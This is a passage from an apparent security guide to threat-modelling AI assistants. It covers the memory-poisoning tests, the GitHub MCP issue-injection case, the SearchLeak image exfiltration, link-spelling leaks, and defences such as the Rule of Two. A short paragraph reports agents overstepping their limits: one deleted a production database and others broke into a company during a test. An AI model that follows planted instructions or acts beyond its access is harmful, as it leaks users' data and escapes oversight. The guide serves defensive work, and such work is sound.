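The team reused the GPT-5-mini attacks on GPT-5 without adapting them, so the GPT-5 column probably understates what a determined attacker could do. The rates also varied a lot with the content of the harmless sessions. When the team shuffled those sessions 20 times, the standard deviation was 43 percentage points for the searchable index. Newer models may well resist more of these emails, as they do other injections. But the attack did not fade over 100 sessions, so an owner can't assume that a planted note will stop working with time.

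Das and colleagues also point out that memory can defeat a model's training to trust tool results less than the system prompt. The memory software places saved notes in the system prompt, so a stranger's text gains trust once it is saved.

They tested four defences. The results for the searchable index were as follows, with the last column giving the average completion rate across seven kinds of ordinary task:

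| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-5-mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 99% |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 0% | 89% |
| Save nothing once a session has read mail | 5% | 0% | 71% |
| Cut saved passages to 80 characters | 30% | 15% | 89% |
| Block sending in any session that has read mail or a note derived from mail | 0% | 0% | 71% |

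The last defence applies the trust-label rule to a whole session. Any note the assistant saves after reading mail gets an untrusted label, and reading that note later makes the new session untrusted. The planted instruction can't cause a theft because the assistant has to read it first, and by then the software has blocked sending. This works only if all text keeps its label.

The averages don't show which tasks each defence breaks. With the last defence, the assistant needs manual approval to reply to a message it has read, and replying to messages is most of what many people want from an email assistant. Saving only the user's messages avoids this problem, but the assistant forgets its own suggestions. Gemini's success at recalling them fell from 95% to 25%. Saving only the user's messages still looks like the better choice for an assistant that mainly answers mail, since it stopped nearly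 all the attacks and broke a less important kind of task.

With no memory, Gemini still leaked the user's details in 5% of runs, presumably because the malicious email was still in the inbox and the assistant read it again. A mailbox is also a persistent store, so a malicious email can remain there even when the assistant's memory is protected.

Designers can also change how notes get into memory. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) recommends validating every update externally, limiting which components can use the memory, and controlling the format of what they save. For example, it is hard for an attacker to fit an instruction into a field that accepts only a date or a choice from a short list.

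### Tools as inputs

A tool's developer also writes text that the model reads, because the tool's description is in the context window from the start. The developer of a currency converter could put an instruction about the email tool in that description, and the model might follow it even if the user never converts any currency.

Some strong defences against injection don't cover malicious tool descriptions. CaMeL hides retrieved text from its planner, but the planner still reads tool descriptions, so the design assumes they are trustworthy. A server can also change a description after the owner has approved the connection. The owner should read the full description before connecting a tool, and ordinary code can save the approved copy and block the tool if the text changes.

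A malicious developer may not need to influence the model. In September 2025, postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, stole emails from people who had connected it to their assistants. Its developer distributed it through npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The name suggested that it came from Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, but Postmark had no part in it and had never published an MCP server on npm.

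The package's first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The developer deleted it from npm after Koi contacted him, but that did not protect people who had already installed it.

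Nobody knows how much mail he took. Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the outside address relies on guesses that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. It is also unclear how long the package was harmless. Koi describes a tool that developers had come to rely on, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives 15 September as the upload date, only two days before the malicious version.

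Training the model against prompt injection would not have helped, because the attack did not use prompt injection. The model called the tool to send an email to the right person, and the tool reported success. The call would also have passed a policy check, because the package added the extra recipient afterwards. Reviewing the new version of the package before installation or checking the outgoing mail could have caught the theft.

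For each connected tool, the source register therefore needs to record who publishes the code, which version the team has reviewed, and whether updates install automatically. If they do, the publisher can change what the tool does at any time, and the team's review won't cover the change.

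## What authority do the tools give the model?

The source register shows who can supply text to the model. A second table, the tool-authority register, shows how much harm the model could do after reading that text. Tool authority is everything someone could do with the permissions and credentials behind a tool, whatever the tool was meant for. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service who is making a request.

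The register has one row for each tool and records six things:

1. The tool's effect. It may read, write, send, execute code or spend money, and some tools do several of these.
2. The identity it acts under, meaning the account that the receiving service sees.
3. The scope of its credential, meaning everything the service would let that credential do.
4. Whether the owner can undo the effect.
5. Who chooses the destination, such as the recipient of an email. It may be the user, the developer or the model.
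6. Whether a person must approve the call.

An assistant for a finance department might have these entries:

| Tool and effect | Acts as | Credential reaches | Can the owner undo it? | Who chooses the destination? | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search files (read) | Shared service account | Every file in the company | Not once the contents leave | Developer: results go to the model | No |
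| Update supplier list (write) | Maya | All supplier records, including bank details | Yes, from the change history | The model picks the record | No |
| Send email (send) | Maya | Her whole mailbox | No | The model | Yes, for outside addresses |
| Run a script (execute) | The server's own account | Files and network on that machine | Depends on the script | The model, in the code it writes | No |
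| Pay an invoice (spend) | The department's payment account | Any listed supplier, up to £10,000 | Rarely | The model picks the supplier | Yes |

The file search tool's account can open the personnel files, which is easy to overlook. The payment tool pays only listed suppliers, but the model can change a supplier's bank details. A payment could then go to the wrong account while the person approving it sees a familiar name.

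A team should fill in the register from the running system, because design documents go out of date. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, warns in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that a plugin can remain available to the model after developers have tried it and chosen another. For the scope column, the team can look up the credential's permissions at the service that issued it, then use a test account to try an action the service should refuse.

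### Why the credential matters more than the purpose

A tool's description states what its developer intended, but the service that receives the tool's requests checks only the credential. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read messages, but the plugin its developer chose can also send them, so a malicious email could make the assistant forward private messages.

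OWASP offers three remedies: a plugin that can only read, a credential with read-only scope, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every draft. The read-only credential is probably the strongest, because the mail service would reject any attempt to send, even if a later version of the plugin added a send function.

A tool's own code can also restrict the model, for example by accepting only file names from one folder. But the credential behind the tool still carries all its permissions, and another tool that runs commands on the same machine may be able to use that credential directly. In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir advised assuming that a model can do anything its credential allows, whatever you told it the credential was for.

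### Whose identity should a tool use?

A tool can act under the user's identity, a shared account or the agent's own identity. The choice affects how much a hijacked model can reach and whether anyone can later work out what happened.

| Identity | What a hijacked model can reach | What the logs show | What happens when the owner revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's delegated token | Whatever the user can do, within the token's scope | Often only the user | The user can still log in |
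| Shared service account | Often every user's data | One account for everybody | The tool stops for all users |
| Agent's own identity | Whatever the owner granted the agent | The agent | Only that agent stops |

Delegated tokens usually come from OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act for them at another service without giving it their password. The program receives an access token limited to listed scopes, such as "read mail". OWASP recommends this arrangement with the narrowest scope that works. The token can't open a file that the user couldn't open, but a finance director's token could still expose sensitive files. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* notes that agents which inherit people's credentials create gaps in attribution, so the logs can be misleading about who took an action.

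Shared accounts are riskier. In one of OWASP's examples, a tool meant to read the current user's documents connects through an account that can open everyone's. The server may not know who is asking, because MCP doesn't inherently pass the user's identity from the application to the server, as Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different*. A server that checks access tokens can get the identity from the token, but authorisation is optional in MCP.

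Auth0, which sells identity software, argues that an agent should have its own managed identity instead of borrowing the user's session. This makes its actions easier to trace and lets the owner disable it without locking anyone out. However, if an agent serves a whole team under its own identity, anyone who can instruct it may be able to reach everything it can reach, which is also the main problem with shared accounts. A safer rule is to allow a request only if both the agent and the person asking have permission. Teams may have to build this check themselves, since *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes identity and trust models for agents as "emerging but immature".

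Credentials can also spread between agents. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant whose powerful GitHub token leaks to a less privileged agent during a task handover. An attacker then asks the second agent to make a private repository public, and the leaked token lets it do so. The register should therefore list every agent that can obtain a credential, not just the intended one.

### Authorisation problems in MCP

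The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused-deputy attack on proxy servers, which connect many AI applications to one outside service. Suppose Maya uses a proxy to connect her assistant to a file service:

1. Maya signs in and approves the proxy on the file service's consent page. The file service saves a cookie in her browser to remember this.
2. An attacker registers his own application with the proxy and gives an address he controls as the place to send replies.
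3. He sends Maya a link that starts a sign-in request for his application.
4. When she clicks it, the file service sees the proxy's usual ID and the cookie. It skips the consent page and sends the proxy an authorisation code, which a program can exchange for an access token.
5. The proxy makes the exchange, then issues an authorisation code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges that code for a token to the proxy, and can now reach Maya's files through it.

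Four conditions make this possible: the proxy uses one fixed ID for all applications, it lets new applications register themselves, the file service remembers consent with a cookie, and the proxy doesn't ask for consent separately for each application. The guidance requires proxies to ask for that separate consent. Before contacting the file service, the proxy must show Maya which application is asking, what access it wants and where the reply will go.

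The attack doesn't require prompt injection. AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, reports a real example in which Obsidian Security found a way to bypass consent on the MCP server of Square, a payment company.

Token passthrough is a simpler mistake. An AI application sends an MCP server a token that another service issued for a different purpose. The server forwards the token to, say, the mail service without checking whom it was meant for, and the mail service accepts it and carries out the request. An attacker with a stolen token can then reach the mail service through the MCP server. The mail service's logs may show the wrong source, and rate limits may not work.

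The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025) require an application to name the server for which it wants a token, and the server to reject any token issued for something else. If the server needs to use a mail service, it should get a separate token for that connection.

These rules leave two gaps that the register should cover. First, they don't apply to servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the application. Such servers take their credentials from the local environment, which may contain a key that grants far more access than the task needs. Second, if a server doesn't specify which scopes a request requires, the rules say that the application should ask for every scope the server lists. The protocol's designers reason that a general-purpose application can't judge which scopes it needs, and that the user can decide on the consent page. A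 user in a hurry may well accept them all, so the register should record the scopes the user granted.

### The GitHub case

A correctly issued token can still give a hijacked model too much authority. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed this on GitHub, where programmers store code in public or private repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository.

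The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to a demonstration account through GitHub's official MCP server. The account had a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones. They filed an issue on the game, complaining that its author was not widely recognised and asking for more information about him. The user then asked Claude to look at the game's open issues. Claude read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request disclosed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and his salary.

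There was no bug in the server's code. As heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, the agent could reach the private information because the server worked through the user's account. A register would have had these rows:

| Tool and effect | Acts as | Credential reaches | Can the owner undo it? | Who chooses the repository? | Must a person approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List issues (read) | The user | Public and private repositories | Nothing to undo | The model | By default |
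| Read files (read) | The user | **Public and private repositories** | Not once the contents are public | The model | By default |
| Open a pull request (write and publish) | The user | Public and private repositories | Only partly: others may have copied it | The model | By default |

The row for reading files shows that the credential gave the model too much access. The task concerned one public repository, but the credential also covered the private ones. GitHub offers tokens limited to a single repository, and with one for the game's repository, GitHub would have refused the requests for private files. The planted issue could still have caused a misleading pull request on the game, but the model would have had no private code or notes to put in it.

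Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid for many agents. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product enforces. The rule would also have stopped the attack, and it lets a programmer move between repositories without changing tokens. But it covers only the tools on its list, whereas GitHub checks a token's scope on every request, so it makes sense to use both. Neither helps if a task requires both private and public repositories in one session. Newer models may resist this particular issue, but the mismatch in the register would be the same for any model.

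### Excessive agency

OWASP calls the wider problem excessive agency, which it defines as a vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. It has three root causes, which correspond to columns of the register. Excessive functionality means the tools can do more than the job requires. Excessive permissions means their credentials allow too much access. Excessive autonomy means the system takes high-impact actions without an independent check. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for LLM applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

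OWASP's separate list for agents recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than the older principle of least privilege, which limits what a program can access. An assistant that can delete files in only one folder may satisfy least privilege, but it still has too much agency if it can empty that folder without asking.

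A team can remove tools the job doesn't need and replace open-ended ones with specific ones. If an assistant has to save a report, for example, a tool that writes one kind of file is much safer than one that runs any command. OWASP also recommends that the receiving service check every request against its own rules, so that the model never decides what it may do. Logging and limits on the number of actions can reduce the damage, but don't prevent it.

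Excessive agency can cause harm without an attacker. Sotiropoulos cites a Replit coding agent that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. A threat model should therefore cover what an agent could do with its access if it pursued its task in a way nobody intended.

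### How much does human approval help?

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so a careful user could have stopped the GitHub attack. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. This is plausible because an agent working through a list of issues makes many routine requests, and a harmful one may look like the rest. But the company gives no figures, and DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports only that the researchers "suspect" it.

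People may also approve a harmful request after reading it. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) list this among the ten risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and warn that confident, polished explanations have misled operators. Their launch post names a real incident for six of the ten risks, but not for this one. Sotiropoulos's slides give an illustrative example in which an attacker plants a false note in an assistant's memory. The note causes the assistant to tell a finance worker that a supplier's payment meets company policy, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment.

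None of this shows how often reviewers miss a harmful request, so a team shouldn't assume that approval removes the risk. If a reviewer approved half of the harmful requests, an attacker would need roughly twice as many attempts for the same chance of success. That helps, but a credential that can't perform the action would reduce the chance to zero.

Approval works better when ordinary code enforces it than when it relies on instructions in the system prompt for the model to ask first. Microsoft advises teams to establish where a system requires approval and how it enforces this. OWASP suggests putting the approval step in the tool itself or in the service that receives the request.

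The reviewer also needs to see the actual request, not the model's summary. MCP's guidance on installing local servers requires an application to show the exact command in full, and the same standard would suit the recipient, attachments and amount in an approval request. The reviewer still can't see what a malicious tool does after approval. For example, postmark-mcp added a hidden recipient to every email.

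Approval is best saved for actions that are hard to undo or that send data somewhere new, because people are more likely to read requests carefully if they see few of them. For a payment, the reviewer should compare the bank details with a record that the model can't edit.

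## What data can leave, and by which combinations of access?

The GitHub attack combined a private repository that the model could read with a public one where it could write. To find similar leaks in its own system, a team can list the data the model can read and the ways text can leave the system, then check which untrusted text could cause that data to be sent out.

### What the model can read

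The first list is the data-exposure register, which has one row for each store of data. Maya's assistant might have these entries:

| Data | Who may read it? | How much can the model reach? | What a team may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Maya | Every message | Login codes and password resets |
| Company files | Depends on the file | Every file Maya's account can open | Files that someone shared too widely |
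| Saved memory | Maya | Every note from earlier sessions | Private details in notes about other subjects |
| Current conversation | Everyone in the chat | All of it | Text that a user pasted in |
| Model trained on company documents | People who may read all those documents | Whatever the model retained | The model can reveal a document without retrieving it |

Company files usually need the most work, because many have broader permissions than their owners intended. For example, someone shares a folder with the whole company to save time, and a salary file later ends up in it. This may do no harm for years, because few employees would think to look there. But an assistant that searches every file Maya can open may find the salaries as soon as she asks about pay. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, cites a 2024 report that customers had found Microsoft's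 Copilot assistant could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

A retriever can check every permission correctly and still expose files whose permissions are too broad, so the owner has to correct those permissions. A simple test before connecting the assistant is to log in as an ordinary employee and search for words like "salary", "redundancy" and "password".

The last row of the register concerns fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a company's own documents. The model may later repeat or paraphrase them, and the software can't check permissions document by document once the text is part of the model. Bhatt and colleagues would give access to a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document used to train it. Under this rule, a company can train a department-wide model only on documents that everyone in the department may read, so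 the more people a model serves, the fewer documents the company can train it on. Microsoft uses a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for training models on company data.

### Who will see the answer?

If other people will see the answer, the system needs to check their permissions as well as those of the person who asks. Bhatt and colleagues propose participant-aware access control, under which a document d may enter the context window only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it (P ⊆ R(d), where P is the set of participants and R(d) is the set of people who may read d).

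Suppose Maya and Tom from finance share an assistant with Priya, an engineer. Maya asks how their project is going, and the retriever finds four relevant documents. The last three columns show whether each document may enter the context window:

| Document | Permitted readers | Maya alone | Maya and Tom | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project timeline | All staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budget | Maya and Tom | Yes | Yes | No |
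| Maya's pay review | Maya and HR | Yes | No | No |
| Incident report | Tom and Priya | No | No | No |

If the system checked only Maya's permissions, it would admit the first three documents in every case, and the model might then mention her pay in front of her colleagues. The participant-aware rule gives the same result as intersecting the readers on trust labels, but it applies before the model reads anything.

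Checking a model's answer can fail to stop a leak if the model is allowed to read everything, as an example from Bhatt and colleagues shows. Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting, with a hidden instruction for her assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a date that matches the figure in millions. The assistant drafts a reply proposing 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it, and Bob learns that the revenue is $7 million. A filter that searches outgoing mail for financial data would probably miss the leak too.

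Under the participant-aware rule, the revenue document stays out of the context window because Bob is not allowed to read it. If Alice reviews each message before it goes out, the assistant can instead ask for her consent to use the document. The assistant has to name the document in its request for this to help, because the draft alone looks harmless.

Bhatt and colleagues also argue that hidden codes like this can defeat the policies in CaMeL, the system that plans before it reads. That seems doubtful if the policy checks who may read the data, because the reply would carry the revenue document's tag however the model worded it.

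The rule is very restrictive for outside correspondence. A supplier has no permission to read Maya's files, so an assistant that answers suppliers automatically could use little beyond the supplier's own messages and public information. The rule also depends on accurate permissions, so a salary file shared with the whole company by mistake would pass the check. Someone who joins the chat next month may also be able to read its history, so the software should either include future readers in the check or hide old answers from them.

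### How data gets out

Data can leave through an obvious route, such as a tool that sends email, or through a web address, which is easier to miss. A program that requests a page sends the address to the server, which can record it. If an attacker gets the model to put a login code in an address on his site, he receives the code as soon as anything requests that address.

The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", pointed out how common such exits are. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), he warned that any tool that can call an outside service, load an image or show a clickable link can pass stolen data to an attacker. A team's list of exits should include at least these:

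| Exit | How data leaves | Must the user do anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Everyone who can see the conversation reads it | No |
| Tool call | An email, invitation or pull request carries text to someone else | Only if the tool requires approval |
| Fetched address | The agent requests an address that contains data | No |
| Link | The model writes such an address and the user opens it | Yes, click |
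| Automatically loaded image | The browser or mail program requests the image when it displays the text | Only open the text |
| Log | The software copies prompts and results to a place with other readers | No |

Logs can leak data without an attacker. A debugging log may contain whole emails, and a support engineer or an outside monitoring company may be able to read it. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends logging each action, its destination and its result, while minimising or redacting sensitive content.

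Teams often limit where data can go with an allow-list, which names the sites a program may contact. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes several allow-lists that failed. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received customers' data there. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could contact Anthropic's own servers, and researchers showed that planted instructions could make it upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. An allow-list therefore doesn't stop data from leaving through a trusted site where attackers can have accounts.

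Sending data only to its owner can also be unsafe. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside sites. Opening such an email could leak links that let an attacker download the user's files.

Even a choice between fixed links can reveal data. Claude's fetch tool could not visit an address the model had made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already opened. Researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out private details by choosing links in order. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

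### SearchLeak

An allow-list also failed in SearchLeak, an attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The feature could read a user's email, calendar and any company files the user could open. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security company that discovered the flaw, explains how one click on a genuine Microsoft link could expose this data.

The stolen data could leave through an automatically loaded image. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft's search engine, Bing. One of Bing's features would fetch an address supplied by anyone, so it could pass the data on to the attacker's server.

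Two trust boundaries failed before the data reached that exit. The link contained text for the search box, and Copilot followed that text as an instruction even though the user had not written it. Microsoft's software also had a safeguard that was meant to make the model's output harmless, but it ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran.

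Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated it critical. Its severity score was only 6.5 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Participant-aware access control would not have stopped SearchLeak, because the victim was the only apparent participant and had permission to read everything Copilot found. A team therefore also needs to control the routes by which data can leave, and to clean the model's output before the browser can act on it. The team should also add text in links to its source register, since a user can submit an attacker's words by clicking a link.

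### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta is a quick way to find systems at risk of this kind of theft. An analyst checks whether an agent, including every connected tool, has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. If it has all three, an attacker may be able to make the agent read the data and send it to them. SearchLeak had all three, although the untrusted content was only the text in a link.

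The most reliable defence is to remove one of the three kinds of access. Willison generally recommends restricting the ways data can leave, because this usually reduces the system's usefulness least. In June 2026, OpenAI released an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing requests. It can stop the model from sending data to an attacker, but it doesn't stop a planted instruction from reaching the model or distorting an answer.

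Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for example, delete a file) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and can't be split between sessions, Meta requires a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. Its main example is an assistant called Email-Bot, which could comply with the rule in three ways:

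| Property restricted | How Email-Bot would work | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | A friend may forward a stranger's text or lose control of his account |
| B | It has no sensitive data, for example in a test environment | It can't manage the owner's real mailbox |
| C | It sends new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft | The person may approve a harmful message |

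An agent's access can also change partway through a session. For example, it can research on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. That ability must not be restored later in the session, because instructions planted in a web page could then make the agent send those files out. Starting a new session doesn't remove the risk if the software loads saved notes that came from a stranger's email.

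### Tracing the paths

The trifecta and the Rule of Two identify dangerous combinations of access, but they don't show which path an attacker would take. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses source-to-sink analysis, a method from conventional software security, to find individual paths. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. The analyst checks which sources can influence each sink and what would stop a harmful action if the model were deceived.

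OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its payment system limits how much each customer can receive. Similarly, ChatGPT has a safeguard called Safe Url that tries to detect when information from a conversation would go to a third party. It then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

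Tools can also be dangerous in sequence even if each works as intended. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a channel through which the data can leave. Invariant Labs (2025), Snyk's research division, developed toxic flow analysis to find these sequences automatically.

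The analysis starts with a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls. It marks how trusted each tool's content is, how sensitive its data is and whether the tool could let data out. It then scores the dangerous sequences. Because an agent chooses its tools while it runs, the analyst has to consider every combination. With n tools there are 2ⁿ combinations, so ten tools give 1,024, too many to check comfortably by hand. Invariant Labs included a preview of the method in MCP-scan, a program that examines the MCP servers on a user's computer.

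An automatic scan depends on correct labels. If someone labels a web search tool as unable to send data, the scan will miss any leak through search queries. IBM Research notes that information-flow control systems usually rely on labels that people write manually, and is working on ways to infer them from an agent's code and behaviour. Invariant Labs' announcement gives no figures for missed flows or false alarms. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes the method as a primary technique for examining agents, but Thoughtworks still rates it only "Assess", meaning worth exploring.

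### Counting the combinations

A small system is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose Maya's assistant has three untrusted sources (incoming email, web pages and shared documents), two private stores (her mailbox and the company's files) and four exits (sent email, fetched addresses, links and automatically loaded images). If any source can influence reads from either store and the use of any exit, there are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible paths for data theft.

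Displaying the assistant's answers as plain text, with no clickable links or images, closes two exits and leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths. The team can compare this with other changes to the original system:

| Change | Calculation | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 2 × 4 | 24 |
| Show answers as plain text | 3 × 2 × 2 | 12 |
| Disconnect the company's files | 3 × 1 × 4 | 12 |
| Stop reading web pages | 2 × 2 × 4 | 16 |
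| Connect a tool that adds one source, one store and one exit | 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 |

Switching to plain text removes as many paths as disconnecting the files, but Maya loses much less by it. The last row shows why new tools should be reviewed together with the old ones. Willison noted that GitHub's MCP server provided all three parts of the trifecta alone, so connecting it would raise the count from 24 to 60.

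The count works as a checklist, but halving it doesn't halve the chance of a theft, because an attacker needs only one working path. Some paths may be impossible. For example, the eight paths that start from web pages disappear if the assistant reads web pages only in separate sessions with no private data or saved notes. For each remaining path, the team should write down what would stop the data from leaving if the model followed the attacker's instructions. A path is still open if the only safeguard is that the model would probably refuse.

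### Harm without a leak

An attacker can do serious damage without stealing anything, for example by making an agent delete files or pay a false invoice. The trifecta doesn't cover this. Willison acknowledged the gap in *Prompt injection* (2025) and welcomed the Rule of Two because it also covers changes of state.

He then found a problem with the new rule. Meta's diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe", but an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter much, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

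Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on what the team counts as sensitive. A team might leave out the supplier list, for example, because bank details don't look very secret. A company's public social media account contains no private data, but an attacker could do a lot of damage by posting from it.

Source-to-sink analysis covers this more directly because a sink can be any harmful action. If Maya's assistant can delete messages, change bank details and pay invoices, there are 3 × 3 = 9 further paths from its three untrusted sources to these actions. None depends on a private store or an exit, so closing all four exits would leave all nine open. A team should therefore keep a second list of harmful actions and limit each one separately.

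None of these methods covers everything. Meta says its rule is not enough to protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an answer.

### What if an assistant needs all three?

Many useful assistants, including most email assistants, need private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate, which is a practical objection to the rule. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses won't fit it easily, especially agents that work in the background with nobody watching.

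Meta's main answer is human approval, but the evidence that this works is poor. Willison reports a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent. Partway through, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. People may be more careful with their own mailboxes than paid testers are with a coding task.

In the same study, Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions automatically instead of asking the user each time, would have blocked 89% of the harmful actions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts across 72 prompt-injection scenarios, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested that the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta".

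That is strong evidence that automatic checks can beat tired reviewers, but weaker evidence that an agent can safely have all three properties. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and gives the example of a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the user's task. He also describes *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks they kept adapting. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

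A better answer is to divide the assistant's work. Sorting, summarising and drafting require private data and untrusted text, but not the ability to send data out without the owner's involvement. The software can display the results as plain text and leave Maya to send the drafts. A separate session can automatically answer routine questions from strangers if it contains only their messages and public information.

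Some tasks will still require sending private data to an outsider, such as telling a supplier when an invoice will be paid. For these, the software can ask Maya to approve the recipient and the particular record before the model reads it. It can then give the model only the payment date, so the model has no other private data to leak if the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction.

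## How have STRIDE and other older methods been adapted?

After listing an assistant's sources, tools and exits, a team has to work out what could go wrong at each one. STRIDE, a six-category checklist from 1999, is a common way to do this. Some adaptations for AI keep the six categories and use a more detailed diagram of the system. Others redefine the categories or add a seventh.

### Keeping the categories: a healthcare assistant

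Nagaraja and Bahsi's *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* applies STRIDE's original categories to an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. Its task executor collects patient records and outside medical information, and its task planner uses a language model to plan the job and write the answer. The system's owner runs a ready-made model on its own servers.

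They used STRIDE per element, in which the type of each box or arrow determines which threats the analyst checks. Their diagram would require 167 checks:

| Element | Threats to check | Number in the diagram | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 5 | 10 |
| Process | All six | 7 | 42 |
| Data store | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service | 4 | 16 |
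| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 33 | 99 |
| **Total** | | **49** | **167** |

To save space, the paper works through only one element of each type: the user, the flow from the user to the web application, a data store called the data pipeline, and the model.

The diagram has eight trust boundaries, which surround the user, the patient records, the outside information services, the orchestrator (the executor, the planner and the data pipeline), the model, the site that supplies model updates, the software that manages model versions, and the logs. Components inside the orchestrator's boundary trust each other, which is risky because the data pipeline stores material from outside sources and the planner reads it. Nagaraja and Bahsi list injected metadata as a threat to the pipeline's store, but an analyst who checked only the arrows that cross boundaries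 could miss it.

They also sort threats into three families:

- Conventional threats target ordinary software. For example, an attacker might take over a doctor's login session.
- Adversarial threats target the model as a piece of machine learning, for example with a fake model update.
- Conversational threats use text to manipulate the model, as in direct and indirect prompt injection.

A single family can include threats from several STRIDE categories. At the model, for instance, a fake update counts as spoofing and a planted instruction as tampering. The families are useful mainly because different people know about each one. Security engineers can filter what users type and data scientists can train the model to resist malicious input, but the two groups often work separately.

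How an analyst draws the model in a data-flow diagram affects which threats they look for. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew it as a process, so they checked it for all six STRIDE threat types. If they had drawn it as a data store, they would not have checked for spoofing or elevation of privilege. They say they would have drawn a model hosted by another company as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as its main threats. This seems a poor rule for most assistants, because a hosted model can follow a planted instruction just as a local one can. It is safer to draw the model as a process no matter who runs it.

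### New meanings: two methods called STRIDE-AI

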